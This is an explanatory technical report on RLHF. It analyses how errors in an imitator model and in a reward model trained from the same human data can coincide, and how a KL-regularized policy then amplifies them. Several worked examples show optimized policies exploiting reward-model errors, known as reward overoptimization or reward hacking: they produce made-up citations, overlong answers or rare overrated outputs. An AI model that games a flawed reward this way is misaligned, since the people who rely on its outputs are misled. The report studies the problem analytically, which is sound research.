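# Correlated errors between an imitator and a reward model learned from the same human data

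## What are the imitator, the reward model and the policy built from them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method uses two learned models, an imitator that reproduces how people would respond to a prompt and a reward model that estimates how much people would value a given response. Both contain errors. Developers commonly build the two models from the same data, the same people's work or the same pretrained network, so they may make errors on the same responses.

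*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against that reward model. These steps are now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

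### Demonstrations and the imitator

The imitator starts as a network that predicts web text. Such a network continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continuing with text about executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and calendar facts. To make the network answer prompts, developers fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method others followed, used about 10,000 demonstrations.

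The technical name for this kind of copying is behavior cloning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives the formal setting: a learner receives a number of independent records of behavior, without rewards, from a fixed expert policy that it does not know, and learns by ordinary supervised training to replicate them. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Write h for the demonstrator's policy (how the people being imitated would in fact respond) and π0 for the imitator's. Fitting π0 to samples from h amounts to lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

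KL(h‖π0) = Σ h(y) · log( h(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over outputs y for a given prompt. It is zero only if the two policies agree everywhere. It is also not symmetric, and the order matters a good deal for what follows. The average runs over what the demonstrator does, so the loss is large when the imitator misses something people often write, and small when it adds a little of something people almost never write.

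The demonstrator can be a model instead of a person. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used roughly a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o. Here h describes people only indirectly, through those models.

### Comparisons and the reward model

For the reward model, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that

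P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(y1)) / [exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))] = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)),

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a gap of one point means that the better response wins about 73% of the time. Training looks for the score function that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)) over the data. The network itself is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Write r̂ for this learned reward and r* for the true reward, meaning what people would value on reflection.

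Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt matter, because adding the same constant to all of their scores changes neither the preference probabilities nor the final policy. Describing how wrong r̂ is therefore requires a convention for the constant, for example that r̂ and r* agree on some ordinary response.

### The policy built from both

The last step looks for a policy π that maximizes

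E_π[ r̂(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π0),

the average learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the imitator. A larger β keeps π closer to π0. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

Developers use the penalty because they trust the reward model only near familiar outputs. Its training comparisons cover a limited range of responses, and its scores outside that range are extrapolations. A policy optimized hard enough for those scores tends to gain true reward at first and then lose it, which researchers call reward overoptimization. According to Lambert, the symptoms include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

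The KL term now averages over the new policy rather than over the demonstrator, so it grows large when π puts substantial probability on outputs to which π0 gives very little. Raising one output's probability from one in a million to one half adds about 6.2 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), while raising it from one quarter to one half adds about 0.14. The policy can therefore produce the imitator's frequent outputs even more often while increasing the KL term only slightly, which is harmless only if the imitator was right to produce them often.

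The optimization problem has an exact solution:

π̂(y) = π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β).

This is because the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π̂), and the first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π̂, so π̂ is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this for any reward with finite Z, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper limit. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists were using it by 2007, and according to Dymetman, the people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

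Real training reaches π̂ only approximately. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) states the closed form assuming that the training algorithm converges to the optimum. The notation is also easy to misread. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) writes the penalty weight as 1/η, so a large η means strong optimization. *Iterative Data Smoothing* uses λ for the penalty weight in one formula and for its inverse in another.

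An invented example shows the reweighting. Suppose a prompt asks for a fact and only two responses are possible: a plain answer, and the same answer with a made-up citation. The imitator gives the plain answer probability 0.9 and the made-up citation 0.1, and the reward model scores the citation one point higher. The formula multiplies the odds of the citation by exp(1/β):

| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of the made-up citation under π̂ |
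|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |

If the imitator had given the made-up citation a probability of one in ten thousand, the strongest setting in the table would have raised that probability to only 1.5%. A small π0 protects the policy where the reward model is wrong.

### Two errors

The imitator's error is easiest to state as the imitation ratio

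w(y) = π0(y) / h(y),

which is above 1 where the imitator gives an output too much probability. Say that the people who wrote the demonstrations would make up a citation 1% of the time. Then w is 10 for the made-up citation and about 0.91 for the plain answer. The training loss barely registers this: KL(h‖π0) comes to 0.07 nats.

The ratio w is likely to be large in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a Bayesian imitator, an idealized predictor that averages over all the hypotheses about the demonstrator that are consistent with the data. In a novel setting, this predictor has to give meaningful probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because nothing in its data rules them out. This makes w large even though the predictor has drawn the correct inference from its data.

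The ratio is undefined where h is zero. This matters in practice because language models normally give every string some positive probability, while there are things people never do. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The demonstrator never takes one of them, the imitator takes it with a tiny probability, and the final policy copies the imitator exactly. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero and the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is tiny, but the policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. The cleanest way to handle outputs with h(y) = 0 is to leave them out of w and separately record the total probability π0 places on them, along with any reward error there. One can also use the inverse ratio h/π0, which is zero at those points.

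The reward model's error is

e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y),

positive where the reward model overestimates. Zhu and colleagues give a small case in which it grows without limit. Three responses A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The data compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. Under Bradley–Terry there is a 27% chance that C wins its only comparison, and then the scores that fit the data best place C infinitely far above A. A policy that follows these scores without a penalty settles on C, whose true reward is zero. The infinity belongs to a table of free scores fitted to the end. Reward models in practice are neural networks that developers usually train for a single pass over the data, so their errors stay finite. But one unlucky comparison still points the wrong way, and here no other comparison involves C. With enough comparisons of every pair the problem disappears: if people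 really choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, r̂ converges to r*. So this kind of error sits on rarely compared responses.

Two more quantities connect the errors. The χ² divergence between the imitator and the demonstrator is the variance of w over outputs drawn from h:

χ²(π0‖h) = E_h[ (w − 1)² ].

In the citation example it is about 0.82, almost all of it from the one rare output. Leaving aside outputs with h(y) = 0, the average reward error under the imitator is

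E_π0[e] = E_h[e] + Cov_h(w, e).

Moving from the demonstrator's outputs to the imitator's thus raises the average of e by exactly the covariance of w and e under h. If the two errors are uncorrelated under h, the average does not change, however bad the imitation. In the worst case, it rises by √χ² times the standard deviation of e, so a small χ² divergence limits the rise even when nobody knows how the errors are related. "Error correlation" means this kind of dependence between w and e under h.

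### What the two models can share

The imitator and the reward model can share texts, annotators or a backbone, and can share any one of these without the others. They share texts when the same prompts and responses appear in both datasets, and annotators when the people who write demonstrations also judge comparisons. The backbone is the pretrained network from which a model is fine-tuned. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model built by adding a scoring layer to a pretrained language model. Such a reward model may share only its backbone with the imitator.

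In ordinary use, the imitator and the reward model are most closely tied when they share a fine-tuned checkpoint, a saved state of the network after it has learned from demonstrations. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model starts from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, so it begins as the imitator with a different output layer. Similarly, the experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) use Llama-3-instruct-8B as both the initial policy and the starting point of every reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) calls it standard practice to give policies and reward models the same architecture, and says that they often share an initial checkpoint and dataset too.

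The policy and the reward model usually share only the initial model they are trained from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports several failed attempts to train one network with separate outputs for the policy and the reward. The reward had at most 60,000 labelled samples, while the policy had 2 million episodes, and none of the attempts kept both tasks working without overfitting the reward. The paper instead uses two networks trained from the same initial model.

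This does not prove that the errors coincide, but it does mean that independence has to be argued for, not assumed. In the citation example with β = 0.5, suppose that people would on reflection take one point off for the made-up citation, where the reward model adds one. If the anchor were the true demonstrator and the target were the true reward, the optimized policy would make up a citation 0.14% of the time. The rate is 1.5% if only the imitator is wrong, 7% if only the reward model is wrong, and 45% if both are wrong about the same response. What happens to the guarantees, and to the policies that people actually train, if w and e are high on the same outputs?

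## Which guarantees depend on the two errors being unrelated?

A guarantee for a policy trained on a learned reward usually combines a measurement of the reward model's accuracy on some set of outputs with an argument that this accuracy carries over to the optimized policy. The argument needs an assumption about how the imitator's and reward model's errors are related if accuracy was measured on human outputs, but not if it was measured on the imitator's own outputs. It is easy to make this assumption without noticing.

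### Bounds that hold however the errors are related

Take any policy π that only produces outputs the imitator can also produce. Its average reward error is an average over the imitator's outputs, reweighted by π/π0:

E_π[e] = E_π0[ (π/π0) · e ] ≤ √E_π0[ (π/π0)² ] · √E_π0[e²] = √(1 + χ²(π‖π0)) · √E_π0[e²].

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because π/π0 has mean 1 under π0, so its average square is one plus its variance. The resulting bound is a distance factor times the root-mean-square reward error on the imitator's outputs. It holds even if π concentrates on the outputs that the reward model overrates most.

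Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to pick a good response given a fixed base policy and an imperfect reward model, which may be derived from the base policy itself. They measure reward error under the base policy, as in the bound above. They also show that no selection method can improve on the square-root form without further assumptions about the errors. For any method and any achievable value C ≥ 16 of the factor 1 + χ² (which they call coverage), there is a problem on which the method falls short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least √C/4 times the root-mean-square error.

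Because the bound is so general, it is loose. In best-of-n sampling, the imitator writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If no two responses tie, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For n = 1,000, the distance factor is about 22, so if the typical error is 0.1 points on the imitator's responses, the bound allows an average error of up to 2.2 points on the selected responses. The KL divergence of the same policy is only 5.9 nats.

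A KL version of the bound also needs no independence, but it does need a condition on extreme errors. If the errors under π0 have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

E_π[e] ≤ E_π0[e] + s · √(2 · KL(π‖π0)).

Without some such condition, a small KL divergence does not limit the average error at all.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ under the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator, where average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. From this they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. For a single response per prompt, the idea is to split the learned reward into a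 multiple of the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder gives

(gain in r*)/s* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in r̂)/ŝ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(π‖π0)) ],

where s* and ŝ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π0, and both gains are measured from π0. The square root is the most that the remainder can contribute to r̂ at a given χ² distance, so any gain in r̂ beyond that must come from true reward. This is also why a positive correlation under π0 does not make unlimited optimization safe: the subtracted term grows as the policy moves away.

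### Accuracy measured on human outputs

All of these bounds use reward accuracy on the imitator's outputs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) obtains this accuracy by assuming that both responses in every training comparison are independent samples from the reference policy, which plays the imitator's role. The proof does not assume that the reward model's errors are independent of the imitator's. With a suitably tuned penalty that includes a χ² term, the method comes within ε of a comparison policy after a number of training comparisons proportional to that policy's coverage divided by ε². The bound on the shortfall contains a factor e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, so a range of five points makes this factor about 22,000.

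Now suppose that the developer validated the reward model on responses written by people. The relevant error is then

E_π0[e²] = E_h[w · e²] = E_h[e²] + Cov_h(w, e²),

leaving aside outputs that people never produce, whose errors have to be added separately. The developer knows E_h[e²]. Putting that figure into the bound in place of E_π0[e²] drops the covariance, which is safe only if the covariance is zero or negative. In other words, the imitator must not overweight the outputs on which the reward model is most wrong.

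In the citation example, people make up a citation 1% of the time and the imitator 10% of the time, and the reward model overrates the made-up citation by two points. The root-mean-square error is 0.2 on human outputs and 0.63 on the imitator's. With β = 0.5, the optimized policy makes up a citation 45% of the time, and the distance factor is 1.54:

| Average reward error of the optimized policy | Points |
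|---|---|
| Actual value | 0.90 |
| Bound using the error on the imitator's outputs | 0.97 |
| "Bound" using the error on human outputs | 0.31 |

The last figure is wrong by a factor of three because it combines two individually correct numbers that don't belong together: an error measured on one distribution and a distance measured from another.

The calculation becomes valid if it combines the human-data error with the distance from the human demonstrators, √(1 + χ²(π‖h)), which gives 0.91 in the example. But nobody can compute this distance directly, because it requires the probability that people would write a given text. It also can't be derived from the distances π–π0 and π0–h, since KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Multiplying E_h[e²] by an upper limit on w is also valid, if one can defend that limit.

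The average error has the same gap, Cov_h(w, e). In the example, the average error rises by 0.18 points, from 0.02 to 0.20, before any optimization. This is the largest rise the χ² divergence allows, because w and e are perfectly correlated when there are only two responses. With many responses, the rise is this maximum multiplied by the correlation between w and e.

If a developer uses a reward model validated on another model's responses instead of human-written text, the same identities apply with the other model's distribution in place of h.

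### Adding failure probabilities and multiplying them

A proof that needs both models to be accurate can add their failure probabilities without assuming that the errors are unrelated. If the imitator fails on a given kind of prompt with probability δ1 and the reward model with probability δ2, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ1 + δ2, however the errors are related.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add probabilities in this way in a proof about noisy comparisons. They compare each of m responses with all the others and score it by its share of wins. The scores are not independent, because each comparison affects two of them. Each score strays too far from its expected value with probability at most 2/m⁴, so the probability that at least one of the m scores does so is at most 2/m³.

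Multiplication is a different matter. A developer who treats the reward model as a safeguard against the imitator's mistakes wants the probability that both fail, which is

P(both fail) = δ1·δ2 + Cov(failure of the imitator, failure of the reward model),

where each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0. With failure rates of 1% each, independence gives one in ten thousand. A correlation of 0.1 between the failures makes it about eleven in ten thousand. If the two always fail together, the figure is one in a hundred, and the safeguard has added nothing. So even a correlation that looks weak in a scatter plot can remove most of the protection when failures are rare.

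Aouad and colleagues do explicitly assume independence elsewhere in their theory. Their base policy is "reward-blind", meaning it chooses among responses independently of their true rewards. They then construct a reward model that assigns each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Under these assumptions, average learned reward equals average true reward for every policy computed from the comparisons and the prompt, including one optimized against the learned reward. The equality fails if the imitator instead favors responses that are worse than the comparisons suggest.

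Their experiments do not settle whether the assumption is realistic. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stands in for people, and much smaller models learn from its judgements. As the theory predicts, the best true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across the settings. But the training comparisons all use the base policy's responses, and gains are measured from that policy's average reward. An imitator that favored bad responses could start from a low average and still produce a curve of this shape.

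### Extreme errors and independent errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that whether a KL penalty protects true reward depends on two properties of the errors. In the paper, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility (r* in this report) and X is the error (e in this report).

The first property is how common extreme values are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues show (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Their construction raises the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, and the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

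For instance, suppose the probability of exceeding t is t^(−3). Raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least one point to the mean and requires a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Getting the same increase with a threshold of a million requires only about 0.00003 nats. By contrast, raising the mean of a normal distribution by one standard deviation requires at least half a nat. Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a limit on the KL divergence does limit the mean. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed construction to language models.

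If error makes the learned reward heavy-tailed while utility is light-tailed, there are policies with enormous learned reward, almost no KL divergence from the imitator and no more utility than the imitator. The formula for π̂ is also undefined in this case, because its normalizing sum Z is infinite for every β. These results hold even if error and utility are unrelated. Training will not necessarily find such policies, and the paper presents them as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They cannot exist if the learned reward has an upper limit.

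The evidence so far suggests that the tails are light. Scores from the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They did not search every sequence, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

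The second property is independence. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then utility grows without limit as β goes to zero (Theorem 4). The theorem's printed statement is false because it omits independence, which appears only in the heading and surrounding text. Suppose V is standard normal and X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, V is unbounded, and U = −V is continuous, so every stated condition holds, but optimizing U drives utility to minus infinity. The printed proof also replaces the average utility of responses above the median score with the overall average, a step justified by independence but not by the stated conditions.

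Independence allows a shorter argument. The optimized policy reweights each response by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under π0, they remain independent after this reweighting, and V has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. The error therefore increases KL divergence without reducing utility. The argument requires the averages of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) under π0 to be finite for every β, which is a somewhat stronger condition than light tails. Theorem 6, a related result about keeping only responses that score above a threshold, includes a condition of this stronger kind on the error.

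Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and they warn that natural ways of weakening the assumption fail. In their counterexample, utility V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of V. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A response can reach a very high score only with an extremely high V or with a mediocre V and a large positive error. The second is far more common, so nearly all the selected responses are mediocre.

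The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it should be 1. Even among the mediocre responses, a slightly higher V makes a high threshold much easier to reach, so the selected responses concentrate at V = 1. The counterexample still shows that zero correlation between error and utility is not enough, because average utility stays bounded here but would grow without limit if the two were independent.

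### How much dependence does it take?

If V and X are jointly normal under π0 with mean zero, reweighting by exp((V + X)/β) shifts the mean of V by its covariance with V + X, divided by β. The mean utility after optimization is therefore

E_π̂[V] = (Var V + Cov(V, X)) / β.

The optimized policy's expected utility falls below the imitator's if the covariance between utility V and the reward model's error is less than −Var V. This requires the error to have a larger standard deviation than utility. If its standard deviation is twice as large, the correlation between them must be below −0.5. This condition is equivalent to learned and true reward being negatively correlated under π0, which Laidlaw and colleagues exclude by definition. A weaker negative covariance reduces the gain over the imitator but doesn't reverse it.

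Real policies show a different pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of the policy's own responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. The fitted curves were d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b differ between the methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

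The simple kinds of independent noise that Gao and colleagues analyze cannot produce the fall. If the learned score is a normally distributed true score V plus independent normal noise X, the true score rises on average by Var V/(Var V + Var X) points for each extra point of learned score, which is always positive. Correlated normal errors do not produce the fall either, because average utility is then linear in d and either rises or falls throughout. For utility to rise and then fall, the relation between error and utility must change as scores get higher.

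Gao and colleagues mainly blame failures outside the reward model's training distribution. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and utility explains the result, because light-tailed independent errors would have prevented it. The two accounts are compatible, because an overlong answer is both overrated and worse. Kwa and colleagues tested only open reward models and mention that OpenAI's might have had heavy-tailed errors, so dependence is a likely but unproven explanation.

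The shape of the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

### Two kinds of dependence

The independence in Kwa and colleagues' theorems is between error and utility across the imitator's outputs, whereas the independence of w and e concerns where the imitator departs from people. Gao and colleagues' experiment is evidence about the first kind. Their reward models learned from the policy's own responses, so they did not have to generalize from human outputs to the imitator's. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters also reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the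 same gap between learned and gold scores. If larger policies imitate people better, as Gao and colleagues suggest, then better imitation made little difference here, though two sizes are weak evidence.

A single bad region can create both kinds. Suppose that the reward model is correct except in a region B, where it overestimates every response by k points, and that all responses in B have the same true reward r*(B). Then

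Cov_h(w, e) = k · (π0(B) − h(B)),

Cov_π0(r*, e) = k · π0(B) · (r*(B) − E_π0[r*]).

The first covariance is positive if the imitator produces B too often. The second is negative if B is worse than the imitator's average. How much the imitator overproduces B affects both covariances. If it produces B ten times as often as people do, the second covariance is also about ten times as large as it would be with a perfect imitator.

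Either covariance can be nonzero while the other is zero. With a perfect imitator, the first is zero, but the second is still negative if B is bad, and optimization can still lower true reward. If the imitator overproduces B and B is exactly average in quality, the first is positive and the second is zero. So finding w and e unrelated does not establish the independence that Theorem 4 requires.

Suppose the imitator gives an ordinary answer 80% of the time, a good one 19% and a bad one 1%, while people give the bad one only 0.1% of the time. The true rewards for the three answers are 0, 1 and −2, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The covariance of w and e under h is then 0.036, and that of true reward and error under π0 is −0.087. Learned and true reward still have a correlation of 0.59 on the imitator's outputs, so a routine check there would look reassuring. The average true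 reward is 0.17 for the imitator, 0.27 at β = 1, 0.11 at β = 0.5 and −1.2 at β = 0.25.

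## What happens to the optimized policy when the two errors coincide?

The combined effect of the two errors on the KL-regularized policy has an exact formula. The policy that training optimizes toward and the one it should optimize toward have formulas of the same form, so dividing one by the other isolates the errors.

### The errors multiply

With a perfect imitator and a perfect reward model, optimization at the same β would produce the ideal policy

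π*(y) = h(y) · exp(r*(y)/β) / Z*.

This policy is ideal only in the sense that the method would produce it if both models were trained without error. It still follows people's habits where outputs have equal true reward, and it changes with β.

Substituting π0 = w·h and r̂ = r* + e into the formula for π̂ gives

π̂(y)/π*(y) = w(y) · exp(e(y)/β) / M, where M = E_π*[ w · exp(e/β) ].

M, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is the same for every output, so it cancels when we compare two outputs, and the two errors multiply. If the imitator produces an output ten times too often and the reward model's overestimate contributes a factor of 100, the policy's probability of producing that output, relative to one with no errors, is 1,000 times too high.

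One can also measure both errors in reward points. If the imitator overproduces an output by a factor of w, the effect on π̂ is the same as if the reward model overrated that output by β · log w points, so the combined error is e + β · log w. A tenfold overproduction is equivalent to overrating the output by 2.3β points.

Small per-token errors can produce tenfold ratios. The probability of a 500-token response is the product of 500 conditional probabilities, so an imitator that overestimates each one by half a percent produces the response about twelve times too often.

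Even if the reward model is accurate, with e zero everywhere, it does not correct the imitator, and all of w remains in the optimized policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two responses 99% of the probability and the optimized policy may almost entirely discard the other. The paper calls this preference collapse and argues that replacing KL with any other f-divergence (the family that includes KL) does not prevent it.

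The normalizer M shows what coincidence adds. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance:

M = E_π*[w] · E_π*[exp(e/β)] + Cov_π*(w, exp(e/β)).

E_π*[w] is above 1 if the imitator tends to overproduce the outputs that the ideal policy favors. E_π*[exp(e/β)] is above 1 if the reward model's overestimates outweigh its underestimates on the ideal policy's outputs, with large overestimates weighted exponentially. Their product is the value M would have if the errors were uncorrelated. The covariance is the weight added to M because the errors fall on the same outputs. An output on which both models are right (w = 1 and e = 0) gets 1/M times its ideal probability, so a large positive covariance raises M and lowers the probability of every such output.

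### The same errors, together and apart

Suppose every response to a prompt has the same true reward, so π* is h. Region B contains 0.1% of human outputs, but the imitator gives it 1% probability. The reward model overrates everything in B by 4.6β, so exp(e/β) is about 100. Outside B, the reward model is correct, and the imitator gives every response slightly too little probability (w = 0.991) because it gives B an extra 0.9%.

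The weight of B before normalizing is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and everything else has weight 0.99. The optimized policy therefore puts 1/1.99, or about 50%, on B:

| Which model is wrong about B | Probability of B under the optimized policy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| Only the imitator | 1% |
| Only the reward model | 9.1% |
| Both | 50% |

The two errors can instead fall in different regions, each containing 0.1% of human outputs. If the imitator overproduces region A tenfold and the reward model overrates region C by 4.6β, the weights before normalizing are 0.01 for A, about 0.099 for C and 0.989 for the rest. After normalizing, C gets 9.0% of the optimized policy's probability and A gets 0.9%, for a total of about 10%.

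Nothing about either model taken separately has changed:

| Quantity | Errors in one region | Errors in two regions |
|---|---|---|
| Human outputs that the imitator overproduces tenfold | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| KL(h‖π0) | 0.0067 nats | 0.0067 nats |
| χ²(π0‖h) | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Human outputs that the reward model overrates | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Root-mean-square reward error on human outputs | 0.15β | 0.15β |
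| Cov_h(w, exp(e/β)) | 0.89 | −0.001 |
| M | 1.99 | 1.10 |
| Probability on the affected regions | 50% | 10% |
| KL(π̂‖π*) | 2.8 nats | 0.33 nats |

The first five rows are the same in both cases because w and e each take the same values on the same shares of human outputs. Validating each model separately on human text would therefore give the same results in both cases. A check that involves both models can distinguish the two cases. On the imitator's own outputs, the root-mean-square reward error rises to 0.46β if the errors coincide and stays at 0.15β if they don't.

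The policy in this example loses no true reward, because true reward is equal everywhere, but half of its responses are of a kind that people produce one time in a thousand. π̂ depends only on the imitator and the learned scores, so it would produce responses from the overrated region just as often if that region were d points worse than everything else and its learned score stayed the same. The average loss would then be 0.50d when both errors fall in the same region and 0.09d when they fall in different regions.

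The KL penalty for shifting toward B is smaller when the errors coincide, because the faulty imitator already gives B more probability than a correct one would. A policy that puts half its probability on B has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats from a correct imitator, which gives B 0.1%, but only 1.6 nats from the faulty one.

Coincident errors can make a region more than five times as likely as separate errors do, which was the difference between 50% and 10% in the worked example. If a region has human probability p and stays rare even after optimization, coincident errors with factors a and b produce a probability of about p·a·b, and separate ones about p·(a + b). The ratio between these is about 9 for factors of 10 and 100, and 50 for two factors of 100. It is smaller in the worked example because B takes up so much of the total probability that its growth is limited.

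A scatter plot of w against e could fail to show any of this. Suppose the example also has a region D, which contains 20% of human outputs and 30% of the imitator's, and which the reward model underrates by 0.41β. The ordinary covariance of w and e under h is then zero, because the mild disagreement in D offsets the strong agreement in B. B still gets 53% of the optimized policy, slightly more than before, because the product form contains the exponential of e, which gives one large overestimate in a tiny region more weight than a small underestimate in a big one.

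If people never produce B, an imitator that gives it 1% probability still leads to an optimized policy that gives it 50%. The ratio w is undefined on B, so B's weight has to be added separately, as π0(B) times the average of exp(r̂/β) over the imitator's outputs in B. Outputs that people produce but the imitator never does don't cause this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a policy with a KL penalty cannot give any probability to an output that has none under the reference model, which here is the imitator.

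### Errors spread over all outputs

Region B is one extreme, where both models are almost right everywhere but badly wrong in one place. At the other extreme, both are somewhat wrong about every output. Suppose that under π*, log w and e/β are jointly normal with standard deviations s and t and correlation ρ. Then their sum L = log w + e/β is normal with variance s² + t² + 2ρst.

Since π̂ is π* reweighted by exp(L), the divergence between them is

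KL(π*‖π̂) = log E_π*[exp(L)] − E_π*[L].

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, use the same identity to measure how far a preference reward moves a policy away from the distribution of human responses. For a normal L, the right-hand side is half the variance:

KL = (s² + t² + 2ρst) / 2.

In the normal case the divergence is the same in both directions. Multiplying KL(π̂‖π*) by β gives exactly how far π̂ falls short of π* on the intended objective, which is true reward minus β times the divergence from h.

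With s = t = 1, the divergence is 1 nat when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 2 nats at ρ = 1 and 0 at ρ = −1. Correlation can at most double the divergence, because (s + t)² is never more than 2(s² + t²), and it does so only when the errors are equal in size. With s = 1 and t = 3, increasing ρ from 0 to 1 raises the divergence from 5 to 8 nats.

A doubling sounds tolerable, and for typical outputs it may be. Rare outputs fare worse. Reweighting by exp(L) raises the average of log w by s² + ρst, which is one standard deviation for uncorrelated errors and two for perfectly correlated ones when s = t = 1. Take the outputs on which log w is more than three standard deviations above its average. They make up 0.13% of the ideal policy:

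| ρ | Divergence | Probability of these outputs under π̂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 nats | 0.13% |
| 0 | 1 nat | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 nats | 6.7% |
| 1 | 2 nats | 16% |

From ρ = 0 to ρ = 1, their probability grows sevenfold while the divergence doubles. For outputs five standard deviations out, the probability grows about 43-fold, and the ratio grows without limit further out.

The limit of two is also specific to the normal distribution. In the region example, putting the errors in the same place raises KL(π̂‖π*) from 0.33 to 2.8 nats, more than eightfold. The normal case is closer to real models if their errors are diffuse, and the region example is closer if their errors are concentrated in unfamiliar regions. The reasons for worrying about coincident errors mostly concern unfamiliar regions, so the normal formula is probably optimistic.

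### When one error is a function of the other

Perfect negative correlation with s = t means e = −β · log w, up to a constant. The reward model then underrates the outputs that the imitator overproduces by exactly enough to cancel the excess, so π̂ equals π*. Yuan and colleagues similarly show that if the imitator isn't already correct, the optimized policy recovers human behavior h only when the reward equals β · log(h/π0) plus a constant. They point out that nobody designs preference data to contain this correction.

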